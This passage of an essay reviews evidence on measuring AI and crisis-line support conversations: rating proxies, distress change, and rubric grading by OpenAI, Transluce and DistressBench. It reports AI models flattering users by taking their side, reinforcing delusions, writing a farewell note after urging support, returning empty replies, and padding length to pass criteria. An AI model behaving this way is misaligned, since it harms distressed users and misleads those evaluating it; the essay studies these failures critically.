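| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
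| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In relative terms, willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things fell by 28%, 21% and 10%, while rated quality rose by roughly 9 to 15%. Like the invented style B, the supportive version scored better on the proxy but had worse results afterwards. A provider comparing the two versions on quality, trust or willingness to return would have picked the supportive one every time.

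The drop in willingness to repair was smallest in the live chats, which are closest to ordinary use. It is also harder to call that drop bad, because a participant in a real conflict may have had nothing to apologise for, whereas in the imagined conflicts a forum had judged the person to be in the wrong. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. We therefore can't tell how much of the gap came from the supportive AI making people more stubborn and how much from the critical AI making them more willing to apologise.

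Participants mostly reported intentions, and Cheng and colleagues didn't check whether participants later reconciled with the other person in the conflict. They did look at messages that participants wrote to that person. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. This analysis was exploratory, but writing an apology is at least closer to making one than reporting an intention to apologise.

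In the experiment that varied the stated source, all the replies came from an AI, but participants who thought a person had written them rated their quality 0.64 points higher and trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points more. The stated source made no significant difference to how much the replies changed participants' view of the conflict. A provider could therefore improve its ratings by changing how people see the adviser, without changing the advice's effect on them.

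These results are suggestive at best for someone in Ana's position. The participants were American adults, aged 38 on average, who were thinking about quarrels. Agreeing that a friend behaved badly is different from agreeing that life is hopeless, and a distressed person might react differently to criticism. But if Ana says her sister is better off without her, the most agreeable reply is clearly not the safest one.

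### People who chose the AI in the first place

A company mostly gets ratings from people who wanted to talk to its chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) tested how much this matters. The researchers asked participants to recall a significant emotional experience from the past month and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned the partner at random regardless of the choice. Participants knew whether their partner was an AI or a human, and they chatted by text for five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the final analysis included 944 people.

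About two-thirds of the participants had chosen the AI. Among them, those who got it rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher and were 1.22 points more satisfied than those who got a human. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI did no better than a human on empathy, enjoyment or wanting to continue. They were about half a point more satisfied with the AI, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the two experiments.

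A model judge (a language model that grades transcripts against written criteria) rated the AI's messages as equally empathic whether or not the participant had wanted an AI. The gap in participants' ratings therefore appears to come from how they received the messages rather than from how the AI behaved. Someone who wanted to talk to a human may find the same kind words less moving when they come from an AI.

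A company's satisfaction ratings come only from people who chose its chatbot, which limits what it can conclude from them. Suppose 80% of those people are satisfied, but only 50% of people who would rather talk to a person would be. The company reports 80%. A health service relies on that figure and sends all its callers to the chatbot, though half of them would rather talk to a person. Only 65% of its callers are satisfied, even though the model is the same and the company reported its ratings honestly. This is a serious problem for a crisis service, because the callers who most want a human may include those with the strongest reasons for wanting one.

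Willingness to return is also an imperfect measure of whether a conversation helped, because a person can be willing to return to something familiar without having got much from it. After a five-minute chat, participants said whom they would choose next time. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The shift also occurred among people who had originally wanted a human, even though most of their ratings of the AI were no better than other people's ratings of a human partner. Five minutes may be enough to make an option familiar.

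The same paper includes a study with OpenAI in which participants talked to ChatGPT every day for a month. Among the 981 people analyzed, the share willing to discuss personal issues with an AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share willing to discuss them with a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. People told to discuss impersonal subjects hardly changed. A company that tracked only willingness to return would count the first change as a success and miss the second.

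An important limit of these experiments is that the human was always a stranger in a chat window. Ana's sister or a trained counsellor might have done much better. The participants were also describing any strong emotion from the past month, good or bad, so probably few of them were in crisis.

### Two kinds of help that people valued

The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in the 1930s, suggests that waiting for people to see how things turned out does not make their ratings more accurate. Its founder, the physician Richard Cabot, wanted to keep boys from poor neighbourhoods out of crime by giving each an adult friend. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) describes how psychologists sorted 650 boys into 325 pairs, matching them on 142 characteristics such as health, home life and aggressiveness.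 A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair would get help.

Counsellors visited the boys in the treatment group about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. They tutored the boys, took them on trips and advised their families. The other boys got no special services. Wartime shortages forced the organisers to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942, and they removed whole pairs so that the groups would stay comparable.

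Joan McCord traced the men thirty years after the programme ended. According to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), about two-thirds of the treated men she found felt that it had helped them, and most remembered their counsellors fondly. But McCord (1978) found in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* that the treated men had done worse than the others. They were more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have died before the age of 35.

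These men rated the programme in their forties, when they knew how their lives had gone, rather than in a moment of relief. But they still had to guess how their lives would have gone without the programme, because they couldn't compare themselves with the matched boys.

The harm is less certain than accounts of the programme usually suggest. Welsh and colleagues searched for death records 72 years after the programme and found no significant difference in mortality. In the treatment group 231 of 253 men had died, compared with 215 of 253 in the control group, and the matched comparison gave a relative risk of 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11). Most of the men would have died by then anyway, so total deaths couldn't reveal much. But deaths before 40 were also close, with 18 in the treatment group and 14 in the control group. Even if the programme did no harm, follow-ups in 1948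 and 1956 had found no effect on crime, so two-thirds of the men were grateful for a programme that hadn't achieved its aim.

Psychological debriefing is somewhat like a single supportive conversation with an AI. Usually, a helper meets someone soon after an accident or disaster and talks with them about what happened and how they felt, hoping to prevent lasting trauma. Many people who received debriefing said they valued it. Richard Mayou and colleagues randomly assigned some hospital patients who had been in road accidents to debriefing, and reported in 2000 that these patients were doing worse than the others after three years. Patients who were very distressed at the start tended to stay distressed if they had been debriefed and to recover if they hadn't. A Cochrane review, which pools the results of many trials, found no evidence that a single session prevents post-traumatic stress disorder.

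One possible explanation is that going over the event so early interfered with a recovery already under way. If so, people could feel better for having talked and still recover more slowly. Helping Ana get through the night is different from making her relive an accident, so the AI's forty-minute conversation with her wasn't necessarily a mistake.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings are best at catching failures that the user can see. If the AI ignores what the user wrote, lectures them, or answers a message about suicide with something unrelated, they will know at once and may say so in their rating.

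Suppose 50 of every 1,000 conversations are obvious failures, and users give a thumbs-down to 90% of those and 10% of the rest. That makes 140 thumbs-down conversations, including 45 of the obvious failures. Staff who read only the thumbs-down conversations will find an obvious failure in about one in three, compared with one in twenty if they pick conversations at random.

Now suppose that users like the 50 bad conversations, for example because the AI confirms a false belief, and give a thumbs-down to only 6% of them. Only three of the 98 thumbs-down conversations will then be bad, fewer than staff would expect to find by reading 98 conversations at random. So a provider can use thumbs-down ratings to look for rudeness and refusals, but has to look for flattery some other way.

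People who feel unheard also leave, and the AI can't help them after that. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who got criticism were less willing to return. If an AI gives Ana perfect advice in a way that makes her close the window after two minutes, she will leave before it gives her the crisis line's number. This is a good reason to require a minimum level of satisfaction, but not to keep increasing satisfaction beyond that.

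However, ratings may be less sensitive to coldness than one would expect. In the experiment that varied the style of the reply, participants rated machine-like replies about as highly as warm ones, while agreement raised the ratings. Those participants were reading a single reply to an imaginary problem, and someone in real distress might care much more about tone. Still, a provider that relies on ratings to detect coldness should check that the ratings do detect it.

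The best argument for taking satisfaction seriously is that comfort has value even if it changes nothing later. People hold a dying person's hand without expecting it to improve the prognosis. If Ana spent forty minutes less frightened than she would otherwise have been, those minutes went better, and she is the main authority on how they felt. For this purpose, her rating measures roughly what matters, rather than a proxy for it. A provider that values her relief for its own sake can count it as one of the outcomes without assuming that it makes her safer next month.

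## Change in distress during the conversation

Ana's thumbs-up records what she thought of the conversation. Researchers can also compare how distressed she was when it began with how distressed she was when it ended. A fall in distress is known as de-escalation, and people who evaluate crisis lines have measured it for decades. The usual statistic is an average:

average change = sum of (score at the end − score at the start) / number of people with both scores

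If Ana's distress falls from 9 to 5 on a ten-point scale and another user's stays at 6, the average change is −2. The harder part is getting trustworthy scores for the start and end of each conversation, which researchers do in four main ways.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own rating | Answers to the same questions before and after | A number for each moment, for example for hopelessness |
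| Silent monitoring | A live call that a trained observer hears once | The observer's ratings of the caller at the start and end, and of the helper |
| Coding of recordings | A tape or transcript, sometimes only its opening and closing minutes | Ratings by coders, who can replay a passage |
| Automated sentiment | The first and last few messages the person typed | A label such as "negative", which software turns into a number |

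The most direct measure is the person's own rating. For example, Janssen, van Raak and colleagues used questionnaires that visitors to a Dutch service filled in before and after chatting (*Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, 2022). But this requires people to answer questions while in acute distress, and again afterwards, when they would probably rather rest. Some services ask only at the end whether the person feels less suicidal than before, so the answer depends on their memory of how they felt earlier. Others rely on call sheets that counsellors fill in, so the counsellors are assessing their own work.

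In silent monitoring, trained observers listen to live calls and rate the caller and counsellor without taking part, so the caller doesn't have to fill in anything. *RAND's Silent Monitoring Protocol for Assessing Suicide Crisis Line Call Content*, by Jaycox, Ramchand and colleagues, describes a version that RAND used in California. The observer rates the caller's distress at the beginning and end of the call, from 0 (not at all distressed) to 3 (extremely distressed). When two observers scored the same 18 calls, their agreement was 0.92 for the beginning and 0.79 for the end, where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less about the counsellor, with 0.56 for whether the counsellor showed empathy.

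The change between two ratings is less reliable than the ratings themselves, because subtraction removes much of the real difference between callers but none of the error. If both ratings are equally spread out and their errors are unrelated, then:

reliability of the change = (average reliability of the two ratings − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the starting and ending scores. The average reliability in California was about 0.86, so if *r* were 0.6, the reliability of the change would be about 0.64. Errors of this size largely cancel out when averaged over a thousand calls, but they make the change in any single call an unreliable basis for judging that call.

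Coders who work from recordings don't have to hear the whole call. According to Jaycox and colleagues, King's team scored the five minutes in which a young caller's suicidal thoughts first became evident and then the last five minutes of the call. Because the first score comes from such a bad moment, regression to the mean alone makes some improvement likely.

### What crisis lines have found

*The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies. About half measured only proximal outcomes, and the reviewers rated 80% as having a high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials. Many of the others left out the callers at highest risk, and most had no comparison group.

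King's team coded 100 calls that an Australian children's helpline taped in 1998 and 1999. Suicidal thoughts and mental state improved significantly during the calls, and the share of callers at imminent risk fell substantially. But 14% of callers were still suicidal at the end.

Mishara's team silently monitored 1,431 calls to a US network in 2003 and 2004. Callers improved on average, though many of the individual measures didn't change significantly. Helpers never asked 50.5% of callers about suicidal thoughts, and they fell below minimum standards in 15.6% of calls. In two calls, the researchers started an emergency rescue themselves because the caller was at imminent risk and the helper had not acted.

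Calls are also harder to score when helpers don't ask about suicide, because an observer can only rate suicidal thoughts that come up. If the helper never asks, a suicidal caller may look untroubled throughout. If the helper asks halfway through and the caller says yes, the caller's score may rise even though only the observer's knowledge has changed. A crisis line that trained its helpers to ask more often could therefore appear to make callers more suicidal.

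The average can also improve when most callers don't change. In a later study of 1,206 calls in Quebec, Mishara's team rated suicidal urgency on a seven-point scale. The average fell significantly, but urgency stayed the same in 76% of calls, fell in 16% and rose in 7.8%. Some of the 76% may have started at the bottom of the scale, where urgency could not fall further.

In *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* (Acosta, Whitley and colleagues, 2017), RAND's observers rated 241 calls to ten centres. Just under half of callers became less distressed, and most of the others didn't change.

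People's own ratings look better, but many are missing. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe their group's earlier evaluation of the Lifeline's online chat service in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*. Visitors were much less distressed after chatting than before. Two-thirds of suicidal visitors said the chat had helped, and nearly half said they were less suicidal. But the researchers could link only 13,130 of the 39,911 pre-chat surveys, about a third, to a post-chat survey.

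Suppose that suicidal visitors answered the survey at the same rate as other visitors, and that half of those who answered felt less suicidal. The share of all suicidal visitors who felt less suicidal could then be anywhere from about 16%, if none of those who didn't answer felt that way, to about 84%, if all of them did. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people who didn't answer.

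Reading transcripts may not show whether a person's distress changed. Mokkenstorm's team coded 526 logs from a Dutch crisis chat, but 337 had no score for change in suicidal ambivalence (being torn between living and dying). Among the other 189, 18 people improved and 15 got worse.

More studies have appeared since Hoffberg and colleagues searched the literature in 2018. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, reviewed 24 studies and found consistent reports of less distress and fewer suicidal thoughts after contact with phone and text crisis services. They still call for randomised trials and long-term outcomes, so the newer research has provided more before-and-after comparisons but done less to strengthen what they can prove.

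### A trial of counsellor training

Hoffberg and colleagues judged a 2013 trial by Gould's team to be the strongest of the proximal studies. The Lifeline was introducing a course called Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training, and Gould's team randomised the order in which crisis centres received it. Observers then monitored 1,507 calls from suicidal people to 17 centres. Some of the counsellors had taken the course and others had not yet taken it.

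The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end were 1.74 times as high with a trained counsellor as with an untrained one (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 2.18). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the share of callers who improved was less than 74% higher. If 40% improved with untrained counsellors, for example, about 54% would improve with trained ones. Callers to trained counsellors were also more likely to seem less overwhelmed (odds ratio 1.46), more hopeful (1.35) and less depressed (1.31).

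Callers in both groups would have tended to calm down somewhat anyway and to say thank you before hanging up. Comparing the groups largely cancels out these tendencies, so this trial is much better evidence than a before-and-after study.

The comparison still can't separate how callers felt from how they talked. Trained counsellors explored reasons for living more often, and a caller who has just spent five minutes talking about their children will probably sound more hopeful. However, trained counsellors were no more likely to show empathy or to ask about past attempts and current plans, according to *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors*, a summary by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center.

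### Easy callers and good helpers

Outside that trial, most evidence on how to help comes from comparing what helpers did in calls that went well and calls that went badly. Mishara's team found that empathy, respect and a supportive approach were associated with better outcomes. But callers who are easy to help are often also easy to be warm to, so these behaviours may not have caused the better outcomes. Callers also differ between centres, with the share at risk of suicide ranging from 3% to 57% in RAND's study.

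Suppose two counsellors, Jo and Kim, are equally good. With either one, 80% of easy callers and 30% of difficult callers feel better by the end of the call. Jo works afternoons, when 80% of callers are easy, and Kim works nights, when only 30% are. As a result, 70% of Jo's callers improve, compared with 45% of Kim's. Jo also sounds more cheerful, because cheerfulness suits an easy call, so an analyst comparing their records might conclude that cheerfulness helps people.

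In *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020) tried to remove this distortion using data from Crisis Text Line, an American service whose volunteers counsel people by text message. They studied the first 80 conversations of each of 4,861 counsellors and identified two problems.

One is that counsellors choose their shifts, and different shifts bring different people. For example, 28% of morning conversations involved suicidal thoughts, compared with 22% in the afternoon. Within a shift, the service assigns people to counsellors at random, so the researchers compared counsellors only within the same three-month period, day of the week and six-hour block. This would stop Jo from looking more effective just because of working afternoons.

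The other problem is that the person seeking help influences what the counsellor writes. Counsellors say "you're welcome" after people thank them, so a naive analysis would wrongly suggest that saying "you're welcome" makes people grateful. The researchers therefore measured each counsellor's habits in their even-numbered conversations and their outcomes in the odd-numbered ones. A grateful person in a counsellor's seventh conversation can then improve that counsellor's measured outcomes without changing their measured habits.

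For two counsellors J and K who both worked shift *s*, the comparison is:

difference in shift *s* = J's success rate in *s* − K's success rate in *s*

Both success rates come from odd-numbered conversations only. The researchers averaged these differences over all the shifts J and K shared, then checked whether the counsellor with more of a given habit tended to have better outcomes.

"Success" here meant that the person rated the conversation as helpful or that the conversation reached a proper close rather than trailing off. It didn't require a fall in distress. People rated 29% of conversations, and 87% of those ratings were positive. About 72% of conversations closed properly. A distress score would be confounded in the same way, because it also depends on who is calling.

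In the simple comparison, counsellors who wrote more positively had better outcomes, but this was largely due to the circumstances of their conversations. Long conversations also no longer appeared more likely to close properly. That link had been nearly true by definition, because abandoning a conversation cuts it short. Writing longer messages and echoing the person's own words still looked promising for improving ratings.

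Even these habits only weakly predicted who would do well. Zhang and colleagues used counsellors' past habits to predict which of two counsellors on the same shift would get better ratings, and were right 56.6% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For proper closings, they were right 50.8% of the time. The method is better suited to choosing which counsellors should take more conversations than to choosing what to teach them, because counsellors who write long messages may differ from the rest in other ways.

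An AI provider can't copy this method within a single model, because there are no separate counsellors to compare. The same model is warmer in one chat than in another mostly because of what the user wrote, so a correlation in the logs between warm replies and users feeling better at the end is weak evidence that warmth helped. But the provider can easily assign users at random to two versions of the model, whereas crisis lines find random assignment difficult.

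### Sentiment in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) compares users' sentiment at the start and end of conversations with Claude. From about 4.5 million conversations in April 2025, the company selected 131,484 in which people sought things like advice, coaching, counselling or company. The sentiment analysis excluded roleplay and conversations with fewer than six user messages. A small Claude model labelled the sentiment of the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale from "very negative" (−1) to "very positive" (+1).

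On average, users ended conversations slightly more positively than they began them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) adds that the most common result was no change and large swings in either direction were uncommon. Anthropic saw no clear negative spirals, which it found reassuring, and suggested that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative emotional patterns.

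The company cautioned that it measured the language people used in single conversations, not their emotional states, so it made no claim about lasting benefits or what caused the shift. It did not follow users over time or study emotional dependency. It also noted that people may describe a problem in their first messages and discuss it more neutrally later, which would raise the score even if they felt no better.

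The classifier's instructions also make this method harder to use in a crisis. Anthropic told the model to ignore the subject of a message and judge only the emotion expressed. In its example, a user feels peace when thinking about death, and the model should rate this as positive. This is reasonable for most conversations, since people can talk calmly about a funeral. But someone who has stopped resisting the idea of dying might also write calmly, and the classifier would record an improvement.

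Anthropic tested the classifier on film reviews and tweets. It was right on 92.4% of the reviews and 67.6% of the tweets, and the tweet score was close to the best published result for that test. Neither test measured how accurately it classifies messages from people in despair.

An average over so many ordinary conversations can also hide what happens in the few that matter most here. If 99% of users became more positive by 0.05 points and 1% became more negative by a full point, the average would still rise by about 0.04. Anthropic sensibly published the whole distribution as well as the average. The distribution would show a large group of users who got much worse, but a group of 1% would be easy to miss.

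### How the change can mislead

People who leave midway often have no final score, so an AI that drives away the people it is failing can look better than one that keeps them talking. Suppose 100 people talk to an AI, and distress falls by 3 points for 70 of them and rises by 1 point for the other 30. If everyone stays to the end, the average improvement is 1.8 points. If the 30 leave early, the measured average is 3 points.

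Automated scoring partly avoids this problem, because software can score whatever a person wrote before leaving. But a minimum conversation length, such as Anthropic's six messages, excludes the people who gave up soonest. And if Ana's last message is negative, the provider can't tell whether she left in despair or because her phone battery died.

People who stay to the end of a conversation tend to be polite, which can raise the sentiment scores of their last messages. Ana's opening messages might score −1, and her last ones, in which she thanks the AI for its patience and says good night, might score +0.5, a rise of 1.5 points even if she feels exactly as she did at the start. A provider could estimate how much of the rise comes from politeness by running the same analysis on conversations about spreadsheets or train times. If sentiment rises just as much in those, the rise in supportive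 conversations is weak evidence that the AI comforted people. Leaving out farewells would also help, though it might remove sincere expressions of relief.

An AI can also calm someone by agreeing with a belief that will hurt them later. Suppose Ana writes that no doctor could possibly help her. One AI agrees that doctors have let her down, and her distress falls from 8 to 4. Another asks what went wrong last time and whether a different doctor might be worth trying, and her distress falls only to 6. The first AI scores better, but its reply may lead Ana to cancel her appointment. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, supportive replies likewise left people less willing to repair a conflict.

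*Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 papers that built or evaluated emotional-support systems. It classified 57 of them as pursuing relief and none as measuring longer-term outcomes, but it coded only titles and abstracts, so some papers may have measured more. It uses the term "comfort trap" for a system that helps in the moment while weakening the user's ability to cope, decide or stay close to other people. Such a system could do very well on a common benchmark in the field, which scores a conversation by how far the person's emotional intensity falls.

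Change in distress can also make a helpful conversation look harmful. If a helper asks Ana directly whether she is thinking of suicide, she may start crying and may still be crying when the conversation ends. A provider that rewarded its model for lowering distress might teach it to avoid the question.

Even real relief may not last, as trials of AI chatbots have also found. In an early study that Gould and colleagues recount, suicidal callers to crisis lines rated their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain at the beginning and end of the call, and again when interviewers contacted them in the following weeks. All three fell during the call. Hopelessness and pain then kept falling, but intent to die did not, and 43.2% of callers had suicidal thoughts again within weeks. The calls may still have helped, since nobody knows how many callers would have had such thoughts without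 them.

### Getting through the next few hours

One reply to these objections is that crisis work doesn't always aim at lasting change. Acosta and colleagues write that hotlines generally prevent suicide in two ways, by keeping suicidal callers safe right now and by connecting people at risk with further help. If Ana's danger is greatest tonight, getting her to the morning matters a great deal, even if she feels just as bad next week. On this view, eight hours of relief may be enough, and a proximal outcome is close to one of the outcomes that matter.

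There is some evidence that a caller's state at the end of the call predicts how they do later. In the early study, intent to die at the end of the call was the strongest independent predictor of whether a caller would have suicidal thoughts, make plans or attempt suicide in the following weeks. This predictor is the caller's final level of intent, not the change during the call. Someone whose intent falls from 9 to 6 has improved more than someone who goes from 4 to 3, but may still be in more danger. The correlation is also not enough to establish intent as a surrogate endpoint.

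A provider that wants people to survive the night should measure imminent risk as well as general distress. Observers who use RAND's form record whether the caller was at imminent risk at any point, and whether that risk fell enough during the call to make a rescue unnecessary. They also record whether the caller agreed to a plan, such as to avoid being alone. A model judge could check a chat for the same things, but its evidence about the user would be limited to what they had typed.

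Studies often leave out the callers for whom the next few hours matter most. In their 2025 study, Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal callers, of whom 88.1% said the call had stopped them from killing themselves. But counsellors did not invite callers to take part if they needed emergency services. RAND's observers did not listen to callers who were too intoxicated or confused to give consent.

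A person can also become safer while becoming more distressed. Ana might end the conversation in tears because she has just told her sister how bad things are. If her sister is now on her way over, Ana is probably safer than she was at 1:40, but the conversation would count as a failure on a distress scale.

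## Grading what the AI said

Someone who reads a transcript of the conversation can credit the AI with persuading Ana to ring her sister. Crisis lines have long graded their helpers through silent monitoring, and AI companies and outside researchers now grade chatbots on a much larger scale. These grades measure the helper's conduct, so the same reply to two people gets the same grade even if, a month later, one is safe and the other is not.

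### How graders arrive at a score

Clinicians usually begin by writing criteria for a good reply. For Ana's first message, they might want the AI to ask directly about suicide, name a crisis line, acknowledge that she has lost her job, and avoid lecturing her.

Evaluators need conversations to grade. A company can take them from its logs, which record real users but contain few serious cases and are too private to publish. Outside researchers more often write the user's messages themselves or have a language model play the user. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully automated test in which one model plays a person at risk and another grades the chatbot against a rubric that clinicians developed.

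Simulated users let evaluators test every model with the same user, which never happens in real life. But a user played by a model reacts as that model predicts a person would, and a user with a fixed script sends the same second message whether the first reply was kind or cruel. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) also tracks the simulated user's mood over a long chat. That mood is a model's estimate for an invented person, so it doesn't measure an outcome for a real one.

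Next, clinicians or a model judge decide whether the reply meets each criterion. If some criteria matter more than others, each gets a weight:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose asking about suicide has a weight of 18, naming a crisis line 15, acknowledging the lost job 8 and not lecturing 4. A reply that does everything except name a crisis line scores 30/45, or 67%.

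Finally, the evaluators check whether different graders reach the same verdicts. The raw percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because two graders who approve of nearly everything will mostly agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

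### OpenAI's scores

In October 2025, OpenAI published an early example of this kind of grading, an automated evaluation on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The updated GPT-5 gave compliant answers in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the version released that August. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to go wrong and warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

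"Compliant" means that the answer fits OpenAI's guides to good and bad behaviour. OpenAI had outside experts review its definitions, but it also uses the guides to train the model. A higher score therefore shows that the model learned what OpenAI wanted, but not whether the guides describe what helps people.

Clinicians also graded answers directly. In 630 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. Across all the mental health topics, the clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of answers, which OpenAI called fair agreement. If each clinician approved of 70% of answers, two of them would agree 58% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Agreement of 74%, the middle of OpenAI's range, would then give a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only (0.74 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.38.

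OpenAI has since worked on risks that become clear only gradually, such as when a user hints at despair and later makes a request that looks innocent. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. It didn't give a starting rate, so the rise could have been from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

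### Larger tests from outside the companies

In August 2026 Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger evaluation. It ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants, which about eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

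The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users with human support more often than older ones did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the simulated users were designed to be hard cases, so these percentages don't describe ordinary use.

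Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as writing a story about suicide or a farewell note. Axios' *Study* (2026) reported that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same response. A model might urge the user to seek support and then write the note anyway. A grader who checked only for the supportive sentence would pass that reply, so the criteria have to cover the rest of the reply too.

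*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is a more detailed test. Its authors work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, and each conversation has its own weighted criteria, 6,901 in all. A language model drafted most of the criteria, and clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added many of their own. Three language models voted on whether each reply met each criterion.

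The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. Reference answers scored 98.7%, but the clinicians who wrote them could see the criteria. The table shows how often models met each kind of criterion and how often two clinicians agreed when grading a sample of the replies.

| What the criterion asks for | Median model | Best model | Clinicians agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
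| No shaming or moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% | 85.9% |
| No harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% | 84.4% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% | 79.7% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% | 75.1% |
| The right resources, such as a crisis line | 70.3% | 86.6% | 89.5% |
| Practical steps to reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% | 80.9% |
| Saying that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% | 92.8% |

Models did well at avoiding bad behaviour and worse at taking useful action. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, its final reply missed at least one resource step that the clinicians wanted. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route, which would be about 2% of all the recognised crises. The other failures mostly involved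 incomplete or generic guidance, or a referral that the model gave earlier but left out of its last reply.

The test also detected a failure that a test treating refusal as the safe answer would have counted as a pass. Claude Fable 5, as the researchers accessed it, returned an empty final reply in up to 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of conversations where the user was growing more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

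Longer replies have more chances to meet a criterion, and they scored higher. The top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and fell to seventh place after a statistical adjustment for length. The adjustment may overcorrect, since a safety plan takes up space. But nobody knows whether Ana would read 747 words at 1:40 a.m. A developer who trained a model on these criteria might well teach it to write more.

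### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

A reply can also do harm by agreeing with the user too readily, which users may not notice. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, built a grading scheme to detect this. They took 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two model judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, graded nearly 9,000 replies for nine behaviours.

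The judges decided whether a behaviour was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. A statistical analysis sorted the nine behaviours into three groups based on which ones tended to occur together. The last two columns show how many standard deviations each persona moved the score from the plain model's.

| Group | Behaviours | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Treats the feelings as understandable; calms the person; affirms their worth | +0.35 | +0.48 |
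| Reframe | Offers another interpretation; explains the reaction; gently questions the person's moral view | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | Agrees about who is to blame; treats guesses about motives or the future as fact; raises the emotional temperature | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Suppose Ana writes that her sister has given up on her. The AI could soothe her by saying "That sounds very lonely," or reframe the situation by asking "Could there be another reason she hasn't replied?" If it says "She obviously doesn't care about you," it endorses Ana's fear as fact, though it has never met her sister.

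Both the friend and therapist personas comforted people more than the plain model did, but the friend questioned their interpretations less and agreed with them more. The friend's extra agreement was mostly with people's accounts of others' motives and faults, and was expressed in fairly calm language. Comfort and agreement were almost unrelated, so a grader can't infer one from the other. After adjustment for length, the friend and the therapist no longer differed in how much they comforted people, but the gap in agreement grew.

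Two annotators from a university counselling programme and 94 members of the public then graded some of the replies. Each member of the public read one post with its three replies, without knowing that an AI had written them. Where both trained annotators had marked an endorsing behaviour as present, the majority of lay raters spotted it in 18 of 30 cases (60%, 95% confidence interval 42 to 75%). They did better with soothing, at 86%, and somewhat better with reframing, at 67%. When endorsement was absent, they correctly said so in 86% of cases.

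The same people rated the plain, friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, at 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A provider that chose its persona by such ratings would have no reason to avoid the one that agreed more. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred an AI that took their side, whereas these raters were reading about strangers' problems and often didn't notice when the AI had taken the stranger's side.

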